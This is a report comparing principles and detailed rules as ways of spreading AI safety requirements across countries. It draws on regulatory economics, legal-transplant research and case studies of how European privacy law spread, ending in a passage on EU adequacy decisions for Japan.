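# Principles versus Detailed Rules in the International Spread of AI Safety Requirements

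## What principles, detailed rules and international spread mean

AI safety requirements are demands that governments place on companies that build or use artificial intelligence systems, with the aim of preventing harm. For example, a developer may have to test a model before release, keep it under human control or report accidents. Because AI companies sell across borders, a government that regulates only at home leaves its people exposed to systems from elsewhere, so many governments want other countries to adopt requirements like their own. They can propose principles or detailed rules. A principle states a goal or a quality, such as safety or fairness, and leaves its application to later judgement. A detailed rule specifies in advance what the company must do, for instance with a number, a procedure or a list. The question of which kind spreads better, especially between countries with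 different values, is older than AI, and lawyers and economists developed most of the ideas for answering it in other fields.

### One aim, written two ways

The aim that the most capable AI models should not endanger the public can be written as a principle or as a detailed rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. The principle is that such systems "should be safe and secure", while the rule requires developers to check models for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. Under the principle, developers have to work out what safety requires, and they learn whether they were right when a regulator or a court judges the result. Under the rule, they know from the start what to do, but they could follow every step and still release a model that is dangerous in a way the drafters did not foresee.

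Many requirements fall between these two. A government could require developers to find and reduce severe risks, which is slightly more specific than requiring "safe" AI. It could require tests for dangerous capabilities before release and leave the method open. It could then add a list of capabilities, with a test and a pass mark for each. Each addition moves a decision from the people who later apply the text to the people who draft it. Schuett and colleagues treat the two forms as ends of a spectrum, and propose that regulators of advanced AI start near the principles end and move towards rules as knowledge grows.

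Most regulatory regimes mix principles and detailed rules. A survey of practice in the UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* found pure versions of either form rare. Regulators supplement goals with non-binding guidelines or "safe harbours" (ways of complying that the regulator undertakes to accept), and they add exceptions to rules. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"*, doubts that anyone can fairly label a complex regulatory system as one or the other. The labels describe single requirements more reliably than whole laws.

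There is also more than one kind of detailed rule. Black (2007), in *Principles based regulation*, a lecture on British financial supervision, worded a stockbroker's duty three ways. The short rule gives the broker one business day to carry out any order of fewer than 10,000 securities. The principle requires the broker to treat customers fairly. The long rule keeps the one-day deadline but defines "customer" and "order" and lists the circumstances in which the broker may take longer.

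The short rule is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to dodge, since a broker can bundle small orders until they pass 10,000. It can also hurt a customer who would have done better from a slower sale. The long rule fits its purpose more closely but is harder to apply, and any gap in its list leaves room for what Black calls creative compliance, which means obeying the letter of a text to defeat its purpose. The principle fits the purpose well and is hard to evade, but it gives certainty only if brokers and the regulator agree on what "fairly" means.

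Black makes the same point about rules of every kind. Certainty comes from shared understanding among the people who apply a rule, and detail alone does not create it. The requirement that a contract have "consideration" (each side must give something in return) is clear to lawyers but to almost nobody else. This is a problem for international rules, because countries with different values would be expected to share less understanding.

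### What each form costs

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the standard economic treatment, calls a principle a "standard". It distinguishes rules from principles by when their content is settled. A lawmaker gathers the information and settles a rule's content before anyone acts, whereas each firm has to work out a principle's content when it decides what to do, and an adjudicator has to work it out again afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write but less each time someone applies it. Kaplow treats complexity separately. Black's short and long rules differ greatly in complexity, but both settle their content in advance.

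Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detailed rule costs 1,000 to research and write and 10 to apply to each case. A principle costs 100 to write and 100 to apply to each case, because the firm needs advice and the regulator has to think each one through afresh. For *n* cases, the rule costs 1,000 + 10*n* and the principle costs 100 + 100*n*. The two cost the same at ten cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

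| Number of similar cases | Total cost of the detailed rule | Total cost of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,050 | 600 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 10,100 |

The rule costs less than the principle only if the cases are alike as well as frequent. Suppose that, of the 1,000 spent on the rule, 100 goes to drafting and 900 to researching one type of case. If 100 cases fall into 50 types, the research costs 45,000 and the rule costs 46,100 in all, while the principle still costs 10,100.

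Kaplow adds that people who can easily find out what a rule demands are more likely to follow it than people who must guess what a judge will decide later. When cases are frequent and similar, rules therefore both cost less and are obeyed more. This advantage shrinks if a regulator publishes its decisions and follows them, because a principle then gradually acquires the content of a rule and its cost per case falls. Kaplow also assumed that the costs of compliance are public knowledge. Later economists dropped that assumption and found a further reason to favour rules, because when only the firm knows its own costs, a principle leaves it room for strategic behaviour that a rule would prevent.

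All of this concerns one legal system. The following extension to several countries is this report's own, and its figures are also invented. If ten countries have five cases each and act alone, each would choose the principle, which costs 600, over the rule, which costs 1,050. If one country instead writes the rule and the other nine copy it, spending 50 each on translation and enactment, the total is 1,950, made up of 1,000 for writing the rule, 450 for copying it and 500 for applying it to the fifty cases. If the ten share a principle, every case still needs its own reasoning, and the total is 5,550, made up of 100 for writing the principle, 450 for copying it and 5,000 for deciding the cases. A country with too few cases to justify writing a rule may therefore have enough to justify copying one.

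A rule written for one country's companies and courts may suit another's badly, and each country that has to redo the research pays a further 900. The two totals are equal with four such countries, and the principle is cheaper with five. A government can skip the research and keep the ill-fitting rule, which saves money at enactment but leads later to bad decisions or to a rule that nobody applies. The arithmetic also leaves out the cost of disagreement. Ten countries may read one principle in ten ways, and a company that sells in all of them has to learn each reading. Some governments will happily pay for a reading of their own, which is much of what it means to have different values.

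### When principles are the more certain form

Kaplow's comparison fits the common view that rules provide certainty and principles provide flexibility. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, disputes the claim about certainty. He agrees that rules give more certainty where the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but holds that principles give more where it is complex, changing and lucrative.

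The argument is that detailed rules become less predictable as they accumulate. One rule cannot cover a complex activity, so lawmakers add others, which overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Well-advised firms find the gaps, lawmakers write more rules to close them, and the new rules create more gaps. Whether a scheme is lawful then depends on which of many provisions an official happens to apply, which is hard to predict even though each provision is precise. Under a principle, a scheme designed solely to defeat the law's purpose risks being found unlawful however cleverly it is arranged.

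Braithwaite had some evidence from his work with Valerie Braithwaite comparing nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States during the 1990s. Australian inspectors, who worked from a few dozen broad standards, reached more consistent judgements than American inspectors, who had hundreds of precise ones and in practice chose which ones to apply. This contradicts the common view that detailed rules produce more consistent judgements, though one sector in two rich English-speaking countries is a narrow base for a general theory.

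Advanced AI seems to be the kind of complex, changing and lucrative case for which Braithwaite favours principles. But the argument depends on binding principles, with non-binding rules as illustrations, and on regular conversation through which regulators and firms come to read the principles alike. Inspectors and managers who meet every year can reach that shared reading, but it is much less obvious that a ministry in one country and a developer in another can.

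Black also reports research that favors detailed rules for enforcement. Detailed rules work better against firms that are both ill-intentioned and ill-informed. They help a large, scattered body of officials make consistent decisions. They also give a firm's compliance staff something definite to cite when a manager objects, whereas people can always argue about what a principle means. Principles backed by heavy penalties can lead careful firms to avoid conduct that the regulator would have allowed.

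### How a requirement crosses a border

Diffusion is the process by which one country's adoption of a requirement makes adoption elsewhere more likely. Political scientists usually distinguish four channels. Pressure occurs when a stronger state, a lender or an international body makes adoption a condition of something another country needs. Competition occurs when a government adopts a requirement to attract investment or to keep its exporters from losing customers. Learning occurs when officials study how a requirement has worked abroad and adopt it because the results look good. Imitation occurs when officials adopt a requirement because respected countries have done so, with little study of the results.

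Laws look much the same whichever channel spread them. The difference lies in how the adopting country chose them. Japan and Colombia both borrowed law voluntarily in the nineteenth century, but only Japan was learning. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) describes both cases. Japan's reformers spent decades comparing European models. They drafted civil and commercial codes largely on French lines, then took German law as the main model for the civil code and left room in it for local custom. Colombia adopted the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators removed the requirement of state approval for new corporations while most of Europe still had it, and restored it at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed it. The legislative records contain no reasons for either change.

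The best-known theory of the market channel is the Brussels Effect, the name Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School gave to the worldwide spread of EU rules. In the *de facto* form, companies follow EU rules everywhere although only the EU requires it. Bradford expects this when the market is too large to abandon, the regulator is able and willing to enforce strict rules, and the rules target something that cannot move away to escape them, such as consumers rather than capital, which often can. Running one version of a product or process worldwide must also be cheaper for the company than keeping a separate one for Europe. In the *de jure* form, other states enact EU-style law. The first form can lead to the second, because a company that already bears the cost of European rules has a reason to lobby for the same rules at home, where they will also burden its local rivals.

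This mechanism doesn't depend on anyone agreeing with the EU. Mei and Broyde (2025) make this point in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* against Bradford, whom they read as treating worldwide uptake as evidence that European values deserve it. Their example is Meta, which earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has been fined more than €2.5 billion for breaching EU privacy law. They argue that Meta changed its systems because breaking the rules was expensive. That seems right about Meta, and it does little to weaken the theory's causal explanation, which was always based on market access. But it weakens any inference that those who adopt a requirement consent to it. If companies and governments adopt a requirement only to keep their access to a market, they have reason to do the minimum.

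The theory's second difficulty concerns the requirements themselves. In The Regulatory Review's *Does the European Union Set or Export Data Privacy Standards?*, Róisín Costello observes that regulatory provisions are easy to track as they move between countries, but the values behind them are not. EU privacy rules give effect to rights in the EU's own constitutional documents, and a country that copies the rules may adopt European understandings of those rights without noticing until later. On this view, a detailed text is no more neutral than a principle, but its value judgements are less visible.

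### What happens to borrowed law

A legal transplant is a law or legal concept copied from one legal system into another. Berkowitz and colleagues asked why some transplants work and others have little effect in practice. They were responding to economists who had argued that the choice of legal family matters most, especially the choice between English common law and French civil law, and they studied the same 49 non-socialist countries as those economists.

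They classed ten countries as origins because these had developed their formal legal orders largely at home: England, France, Germany, the United States, Austria, Switzerland and the four Nordic countries. The other 39 were transplants. They counted eleven transplants as receptive, either because the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because its people already knew its basic principles, as English settlers in Australia did. That left 28 unreceptive transplants. For the outcome, they built an index of "legality", or how well legal institutions work, from survey scores for 1980 to 1995 on the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, the risk that the state would seize property and the risk that contracts would be broken. Then they ran a regression that also took account of legal family and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

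Receptive transplants showed no detectable difference from origins on the index. Unreceptive transplants scored 3.0 points lower, about 70 per cent of a standard deviation. French legal origin also lowered the score, by about 2.1 points, but legal families alone could not explain the pattern. Weaker legality went with lower income per head. The implied loss for an unreceptive transplant is one unit on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 60 per cent of income. Berkowitz and colleagues found that transplantation had no effect on income except through legality.

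They also compared the written protections for shareholders and creditors across origins and transplants, and found no significant difference in 19 of 22 comparisons. The groups did differ in how well the law worked.

Their explanation is that law works only among people who understand it. Even "do not steal" leaves questions open, such as whether it covers taking from a common pool or overgrazing shared land, and people answer them based on the values they grew up with. When China introduced the limited liability company in the early twentieth century, many firms took the name but continued to operate as unincorporated family businesses. People do not use a borrowed law if they cannot see its meaning, and if nobody uses it, nobody demands courts and officials good enough to apply it.

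This finding can be applied to AI requirements to some extent, but with care. The researchers coded receptiveness themselves from historical sources, and the legality scores are largely based on perceptions. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries, so it is hard to separate receptiveness from membership of a group of rich countries in a sample of 49, though the result held under several other ways of coding the countries. The study also concerns whole legal systems, most of them borrowed in the nineteenth century, and Berkowitz and colleagues did not compare principles with detailed rules. Adapted law can still be detailed. Japan adapted detailed codes by rewriting them, which required lawyers able to do that work.

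### Three expectations and three tests

These arguments lead to three rival expectations about AI safety requirements.

On one view, principles spread more easily than detailed rules because each country can fit them to its own values. A government that would never accept a foreign testing protocol can accept that AI should be safe and decide for itself what that requires. The Japanese case gives this view some support, since the drafters left latitude where custom differed. One objection is that countries may be agreeing on a word but not on what it means. Black raised this problem in European financial law, where a broad duty to act in customers' best interests let Britain demand far more of its firms than many other member states would. Black warned that such differences could defeat the harmonisation the duty was meant to bring. If the view is right, countries with unlike values should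 adopt principles more readily than rules, and the resulting conduct should still recognisably serve the original aim.

The opposing view is that detailed rules spread more easily because officials can copy them and outsiders can check compliance. A small ministry with three AI specialists can enact a threshold or a list that it could not have devised itself, and a trading partner can see whether companies there meet it. Anyone who holds this view has to explain the unreceptive transplants, many of which had good statutes. If the view is right, numbers and lists will reappear abroad nearly word for word, and breaches will be discovered and have consequences.

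The remaining expectation is that incentives and administrative capacity matter more than form. Black came close to this view, saying that a firm's attitude, its incentives and the style of enforcement all shape behaviour alongside the wording. A paper on financial regulation, which Regulation Asia covered in *Rules vs Principles*, likewise favoured neither form and attributed good economic results to the quality of implementation, supervisory capacity and transparency. Form still mattered, however, as the paper advised less developed markets to begin by fixing hard minimum levels of capital and liquidity. If incentives and capacity matter most, the same text should succeed in one country and fail in another, depending on penalties, market access and the number of competent staff.

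More than one of these may be true at once, since a text that governments sign readily may also be easy for companies to ignore. That is why the same three questions apply to every case.

- **Adoption on paper:** does the requirement appear in a country's laws, guidance or strategy, whatever its legal force?
- **Binding force:** is it law, does it fall on an identified party, and does a breach have a consequence?
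- **Compliance in practice:** do regulated firms and authorities behave as the requirement demands?

A national strategy that endorses "safe and trustworthy AI" meets only the test of adoption. A statute that requires developers above a certain size to report accidents, on pain of a fine, also meets the test of binding force. It meets the third test, practice, only if developers file the reports and someone reads them. A country can pass the first two tests and deliberately fail the third, as some did with international bank rules. Scholars call this mock compliance. Practice can also come before adoption. Under the *de facto* Brussels Effect, companies follow EU rules in countries that have not adopted them.

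Evidence is scarcer for each successive test. Statutes are easy to count, but finding out what firms do takes inspections, audits or leaks. Evidence is also scarcer for principles than for detailed rules. A researcher can establish whether a company ran a required test, but deciding whether its model was "safe" requires a judgement on which countries differ. Detailed rules may therefore seem to produce better compliance partly because compliance with them is easier to observe.

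## Privacy law: how the European model spread to other countries

Data privacy laws control what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people, such as hospital records or a shop's list of customers. These laws are a good first test of the three expectations because European institutions offered other countries short lists of principles and later a long, detailed code, and researchers have for years counted and compared the laws based on them.

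### From short lists to a long code

The OECD adopted its privacy Guidelines in 1980. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, followed in 1981 with a treaty known as Convention 108. The Guidelines are a recommendation, while the Convention binds the countries that join it, but both are short and their content is much the same. Under both, organisations should collect personal data lawfully and fairly, and no more than they need. They should keep it accurate, state why they want it, use it only for compatible purposes and protect it with reasonable safeguards. People should be able to see and correct the data about themselves. Neither text specifies how much data is too much or which safeguards are reasonable.

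The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 kept these principles and added more specific requirements. An organisation needed a lawful basis for using personal data, chosen from a fixed list that included consent and the performance of a contract. Each member state had to set up an independent authority to supervise the law. With some exceptions, organisations could send data only to countries with an "adequate" level of protection, which gave other governments a commercial reason to copy European law.

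The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018, is far more detailed. For example, it keeps a general duty to take suitable security measures but also requires organisations to report data breaches to the regulator, normally within 72 hours. Some organisations must appoint a data protection officer. An organisation must also carry out an impact assessment, a written study of the dangers to the people concerned, before a risky use of data. Individuals gain a right to data portability, which lets them take their data from one provider to another. The maximum fine for a company depends on its annual turnover.

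The GDPR still contains open principles such as fairness alongside detailed rules, so legislators who copy from it can choose between the two. The commercial reason for copying is roughly the same for both. If countries copy some parts and not others, the reason is probably something about the parts themselves.

The United States backed a rival model through APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. APEC's Privacy Framework of 2005 is a set of principles that no court can enforce, and its Cross-Border Privacy Rules let companies volunteer for certification. Eight governments had joined the certification scheme by January 2019, but only the United States and Japan had appointed the bodies that certify companies. The newsletter Privacy Laws & Business (2019) reported 24 certified companies in the United States and three in Japan after six years. Governments had adopted the scheme, but it was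 hardly used. The principles may not be the reason, since certification was voluntary and seems to have offered companies little.

### Counting the copies

*172 countries with data privacy laws* (Graham Greenleaf, 2025) dates the first national law to Sweden in 1973 and counts 172 countries with one by March 2025. Greenleaf's earlier totals were 76 in 2011, 132 at the start of 2019 and 157 by March 2022 (*Now 157 Countries*, 2022). Countries have adopted their first such law at an average rate of 3.3 a year since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws matter more than new ones, because few countries are left without a law.

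Greenleaf warned in Privacy Laws & Business in 2019 that his list records only whether a law meets minimum formal requirements, not whether it is enforced. Lebanon qualified although its law created no data protection authority, and Bhutan qualified although its regulator was not fully independent. The list also counts some territories with their own laws, such as Jersey and Hong Kong, as countries.

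The total number of laws also doesn't show where they came from, because a country might have taken its principles from the OECD. In 2012 Greenleaf devised a second measure to address this. He separated the elements that European and non-European standards share from those found only in the European standards, then counted how many of the European elements each law outside Europe had adopted. His slides for Privacy Laws & Business (2018) list nine elements found in both the OECD Guidelines and Convention 108, and ten more found only in the 1995 Directive. A law with only the first nine could be based on either OECD or European standards, but each of the other ten is a sign of European influence.

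European privacy law influenced other countries earlier and more widely than many had assumed. *The European model* (Jeanne Saliou, 2021), an article for the French privacy regulator, reports a 2012 finding that 32 of the 39 privacy laws outside Europe were very similar to the Directive, four years before the EU adopted the GDPR. By September 2018, the world's 128 privacy laws contained on average at least seven of the ten European elements, though that average includes Europe's own laws, which presumably raise it. Among the twenty largest economies outside Europe that had a privacy law, the average was six.

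This method records whether an element is present, but not how a country words or applies it. It can also make a rule look European when it began elsewhere. *Data Protection* (Cottier and Greenleaf, 2022), a study of African laws, traces the duty to report data breaches to a 2003 Californian statute. The EU adopted the idea when it drafted the GDPR, and African legislators then took it from European models.

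### Which parts countries copy

Cottier and Greenleaf compared 35 African laws on 38 features. Almost all contain the principles of the 1980s. All 35 give people a right to correct their data, 34 give them a right to see it, 33 require reasonable security and 32 limit collection. The laws also clearly match the additions of 1995.

Other countries have adopted features from the GDPR period less consistently. The common ones include stronger powers for regulators, stricter conditions for consent, extra protection for biometric and genetic data, and a duty to report breaches to the regulator. A "right to be forgotten" and a requirement to build data protection into the design of systems are less common. Features specific to the GDPR appear sporadically, most often a duty to tell affected people about a breach, data portability, fines based on turnover and compulsory data protection officers.

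The dates of the laws partly explain why principles appear to have spread more widely than detailed rules. Many of the 35 laws are older than the GDPR and could not have copied it, and recent ones, such as Kenya's and Rwanda's, contain more of it. Among the newer features, whether a provision is a principle or a detailed rule is also a poor predictor of its spread. For example, the detailed rule on breach notification has spread widely, but the principle of data protection by design has not.

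Benin fits the simple story even less well. Greenleaf judged its 2017 code the most GDPR-like law outside the EU, and it copied impact assessments, data protection officers, portability and breach notification. It left out certification, but also the principle that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance, and the GDPR's version of the principle of collecting as little data as possible. The missing collection principle may matter little, because Benin's law limits collection in the older wording.

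Asian governments have been more selective. Saliou found that only seven had adopted or were considering the right to portability, and only three the rule that foreign companies must appoint a local representative. *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* (Mike Swift, 2023) reports Greenleaf's estimate that up to 67 countries outside Europe show significant GDPR influence. Greenleaf added that "which bits of the GDPR are emulated varies a great deal".

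Detailed rules can also stay in force abroad after they have stopped being useful. Many African laws still require organisations to notify the regulator, or obtain its authorisation, before they begin processing data. The EU had a similar notification requirement under the Directive but dropped it in the GDPR because it produced paperwork with little benefit. A principle such as "use reasonable safeguards" doesn't become outdated in this way, because its application can change while the text stays the same.

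Shared language and legal tradition made copying easier. Senegal's law lets organisations link separate data files only if the link causes no discrimination or loss of rights for the people concerned. Seven other African countries, including Mauritania, Gabon and Algeria, have the same French sentence in their laws. An association of French-speaking privacy regulators also helped Madagascar revise its draft law. *Comparing African Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier, 2020) found nothing distinctively African in the legislation as a whole, which by then covered 32 of the continent's 55 countries.

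### Measuring how alike the texts are

The results of a checklist comparison depend on which features the researcher chooses. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, instead used a computer to compare the laws' wording. They presented the work as slides in October 2024 and do not seem to have published a full paper, so it is hard to check how they selected, translated and prepared the laws.

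One of their measures is the Jaccard distance. To calculate it, list the pieces of text that occur in each law, divide the number of pieces that both laws contain by the number that at least one contains, and subtract the result from 1:

Jaccard distance = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The distance between two texts runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no words in common. The clauses "firms must obtain consent" and "firms must obtain written consent" share four words out of five, so the distance between them is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. "Companies shall seek permission" means almost the same as the first clause but shares no words with it, so the distance is 1. "Firms must not obtain consent" reverses the meaning of the first clause, yet the distance is still 0.2.

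McNicholas and Crum apply the same formula to n-grams, short strings of text. To show what the numbers mean, they also measure pairs of laws with a known history.

| Texts compared | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|
| Identical texts | 0 |
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and Britain's of 1948 (known copying) | 0.541 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 (known influence) | 0.632 |
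| **Privacy laws, average of all pairs** | **0.752** |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 (known influence) | 0.768 |
| Italian and US hearsay rules (known influence) | 0.921 |
| US and German tax rules on charities (unrelated) | 0.926 |
| Texts with no string in common | 1 |

The average pair of privacy laws is thus about as close as the first American copyright statute was to its British model. The two texts are plainly related, but neither is a copy of the other. A short distance between texts is good evidence of copying, but a long one does not rule out influence, particularly where ideas have passed from one language to another. The Italian hearsay rules, for example, drew on the American ones, yet the two score almost the same as a pair of unrelated laws.

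The amount of near-copying among privacy laws depends heavily on how it is measured. About 14 per cent of privacy-law pairs had a distance below 0.69, the cut-off that McNicholas and Crum use for similar texts. That is slightly more than the 12.6 per cent they found among gaming compacts, the agreements between US states and Native American tribes on casinos. But on their other main measure, cosine distance, which reflects how often each string occurs, only 1.4 per cent of privacy-law pairs counted as similar, against 7.4 per cent of gaming compacts.

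Their main finding is less sensitive to this. Privacy laws are growing more alike as more countries enact a simplified European-style template, and there are now more near-copies than ever. However, the closest resemblances tend to be among neighbours, and laws are not steadily converging on the European originals. Legislators in a small country may well be copying a neighbour's shortened version and have little direct contact with the GDPR.

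McNicholas and Crum attribute many new adoptions of privacy laws to imitation rather than learning, because countries have copied one another so quickly. The laws in each of the four most similar pairs were 3.5 years apart on average, compared with more than eight years for gaming compacts and at least 28 for bills of rights. Lulls in adoption took up 13.5 per cent of the period for privacy laws and 52 per cent for systems of classifying hospital patients.

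Speed is only indirect evidence, though, because a country that borrowed its neighbour's three-year-old text in 2015 could still have studied twenty years of experience with the Directive. Domestic politics also affect timing. Rafael Zanatta, who directs the think tank Data Privacy Brasil, told Swift that Brazil's law passed in 2018 thanks to the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, an outgoing president willing to sign it, and the national team's early exit from the World Cup, which kept Congress at work.

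The study compares other countries' laws with the GDPR's list of six lawful bases for using data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and the organisation's legitimate interests. Zambia's law has all six in nearly the same words. Barbados also has all six and adds the administration of justice. Antigua and Barbuda omits legitimate interests, and Zimbabwe omits contracts and adds implied consent.

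Requirements for impact assessments vary far more between countries. The GDPR requires an assessment whenever a use of data is likely to create a "high risk" to people, and always requires one in three cases: automated decisions with legal effect, large-scale use of sensitive data and systematic monitoring of public places. Barbados adopted the general test and applied it to new technologies, while Zambia adopted the three cases. Trinidad and Tobago wrote its own test for projects by public bodies, and Zimbabwe has no requirement.

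One article of the GDPR offered both a principle and a detailed list, and two countries made opposite choices between them. The lawful bases are also a hybrid. They are easy to copy because they form a closed list, but entries such as "legitimate interests" are vague enough for each country's judges to fill in. Saliou stresses that courts and regulators can give the same GDPR phrase very different meanings. A legislature can enact such a list quickly without deciding much, whereas an impact assessment creates new work for firms and officials with each risky project.

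Comparing texts can therefore show that one country borrowed from another, and sometimes which version it used, but not whether the borrowed words mean the same thing in the new country. McNicholas and Crum also expect economic pressure to produce the closest copies but the least effective protection, and cooperation between governments to produce slightly looser copies that work better.

### After the law is passed

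Many borrowed privacy laws have little binding force because nobody can punish a breach. The Washington think tank CEPA has mapped GDPR-style laws country by country. Indonesia passed its law in 2022 and planned a supervisory authority for 2024, but had not created one by mid-2025. Egypt's 2020 law grants detailed rights, but CEPA found them of little use without a regulator or official guidance. It also found that Zambia had no effective penalties or independent regulator, and that unclear penalties weakened Uganda's supervisory authority.

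Peer Sonnenberg, in *A Regulatory Clustering of Privacy Laws*, scored the laws of seven countries and found that Ghana's and Brazil's were closest to the GDPR but ranked lowest for enforcement. Sonnenberg suggests that embedding a foreign system in domestic law makes it harder to enforce. The result is suggestive and agrees with what Berkowitz and colleagues found for borrowed law in general, but the sample is small and the scores are based only on the written law. The same method ranks China highest for enforcement, although Sonnenberg considers the actual protection of personal data there the lowest of the seven.

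Direct evidence about companies is rare. The best comes from Switzerland, where a revised law modelled closely on the GDPR took effect in September 2023. In *Automated Boilerplate*, Nenadic and Rodriguez (2025) collected privacy policies from websites about a week before that date and again a month after it. They used GPT-5 to check each policy for seven items, such as why the site uses data and the right to have data erased, after testing the model on 120 policies that human readers had marked. The comparison group was EU websites that the Swiss law was unlikely to affect.

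| Websites | Share with a privacy policy, August → October | Average share of policies containing each item, August → October |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss, few EU visitors | 34.2% → 40.0% | 61.4% → 64.9% |
| Swiss, also popular in the EU | 37.1% → 43.6% | 67.4% → 70.1% |
| EU only | 35.3% → 36.9% | 76.4% → 76.3% |

Swiss policies improved while EU policies hardly changed, which is reasonable evidence that the new law caused the improvement. The measured effect is modest but may be an underestimate, since some firms will have rewritten their policies before August or after October.

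Swiss law prompted firms to act, but many of them then wrote what the GDPR requires. Among Swiss sites with few EU visitors, the largest gains were in mentions of the right to portability (up 6.7 points) and the right to complain to the regulator (up 6.1 points). Swiss law does not require a policy to mention either right, but the GDPR does. In October, 61 per cent of these policies referred to the GDPR and only 41 per cent to Switzerland's own law.

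Online generators, which ask a firm some questions and assemble a policy from standard clauses, help to explain this. About 18 per cent of the policies on these sites named one. Individual items appeared up to 15 percentage points more often in generated policies than in others, although the firms that use generators may be more careful anyway. A small business can therefore meet some duties in a long foreign code by filling in a questionnaire, but only duties that standard clauses can satisfy. Nenadic and Rodriguez did not check whether the sites handled data as their policies promised. Switzerland is also an easy case because it is a rich neighbour of the EU with capable courts and many firms already familiar with European rules.

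Companies do not always voluntarily extend European protections to customers elsewhere. *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 web pages for two years from November 2017 and found that most US online services gave EU consumers better protection than American consumers. Nenadic and Rodriguez list other studies that found European rules influencing websites beyond where those rules legally apply, so the evidence for a *de facto* Brussels Effect in privacy is mixed.

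### Whether poorer countries can administer the rules

Critics object that poorer countries are adopting duties they cannot administer. Clarisse Girot, who then directed the Asia office of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Saliou that the GDPR was a "disproportionate" standard for countries that try to absorb decades of European lawmaking in a few years. She said that neither companies nor authorities have the means to handle impact assessments, portability, certification and codes of conduct. In a doctoral thesis, Ajuna (2025) argues that European models do not fully meet the needs of African societies with a more collective outlook.

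ITIF, a Washington think tank, takes the argument furthest in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (January 2026), which calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". Its point about scarce officials and money is plausible and consistent with CEPA's map, but its economic evidence is much weaker. ITIF cites a study in which tighter data restrictions cut output by 9.1 per cent in South Africa and 7.8 per cent in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. But South Africa's privacy law became fully enforceable only in 2021, and Indonesia passed its own only in 2022. ITIF also blames the GDPR for laws that force companies to store data locally. The GDPR does not require local storage, although its restrictions on transfers abroad can have a similar effect.

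The capacity objection applies to some detailed rules more than others. In Kaplow's account, a detailed rule takes a lot of work to write but little to apply, so a poor country should gain by copying one. This is true of a list of lawful bases or a 72-hour deadline, but a rule requiring an impact assessment fixes only the procedure. The firm must still judge how risky each project is, and an official must check that judgment. A country that copies such a rule saves drafting work but still needs expertise in every case. Requirements to test AI models before release are more like impact assessments than like lists or deadlines.

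Some governments have reduced the burden of European-style privacy law by leaving out the heaviest parts, as Zimbabwe did with impact assessments, or by exempting themselves, as Tunisia did for public bodies when it adapted the French law. Others may prefer a shorter binding text. *The Modernized Convention on Personal Data Protection*, a paper that urges Canada to join the 2018 update of Convention 108, calls that treaty a more "importable" standard than the GDPR for many countries outside Europe. Eight states outside the Council of Europe had joined the original Convention by 2021, including Senegal, Mexico and Uruguay. The treaty allows no reservations, so members cannot opt out of individual provisions, but its general principles leave them a good deal of room in how they apply them.

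## Japan and China: European privacy rules under different values

Japan and China both rewrote their privacy laws with European law in mind, and both laws share many concepts with the GDPR. The EU has formally approved Japan's law but not China's, and Chinese authorities use some of what they borrowed for purposes that few Europeans would call privacy. Because both governments could copy from the same European text, comparing them shows how values and incentives affect a requirement after another country adopts its wording.

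### How an adequacy decision works

The EU gives its approval through an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for European organisations to send data there freely. The Commission looks at the rules that bind companies in that country and at what its police and intelligence services may do with the data. The GDPR requires it to consider the rule of law, respect for human rights and the independence of the privacy regulator, among other things. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes a decision, a board of the EU's national privacy regulators gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the text, and the Commission adopts it.

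"Adequate" is a principle, and for twenty years it was unclear exactly how much protection it required. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, traces the word to a compromise. Before 1995 many European countries demanded "equivalent" protection abroad, but the Directive kept equivalence for EU members and asked only for adequacy from everyone else. The Commission then applied the word generously, approving Argentina in 2003 in a four-page decision. In 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that adequate means "essentially equivalent" to protection within the EU.

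A foreign privacy system can be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's without being identical. In the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.1.2019* (2019), which approved Japan, the European Commission explained that it asks whether the foreign system as a whole delivers the required protection, including through supervision and enforcement, rather than looking for "point-to-point replication" of EU rules. In Kaplow's terms, the EU has accepted the work of applying a principle to each country afresh, which took two years in Japan's case.

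A country that passes the EU's adequacy assessment gains a commercial advantage, because the EU treats transfers of personal data to it like transfers between member states. Companies in other countries need a substitute. They can sign the EU's standard contract clauses, which they may not alter, or ask a European regulator to approve internal rules for the whole corporate group, which is slow and expensive for all but large multinationals.

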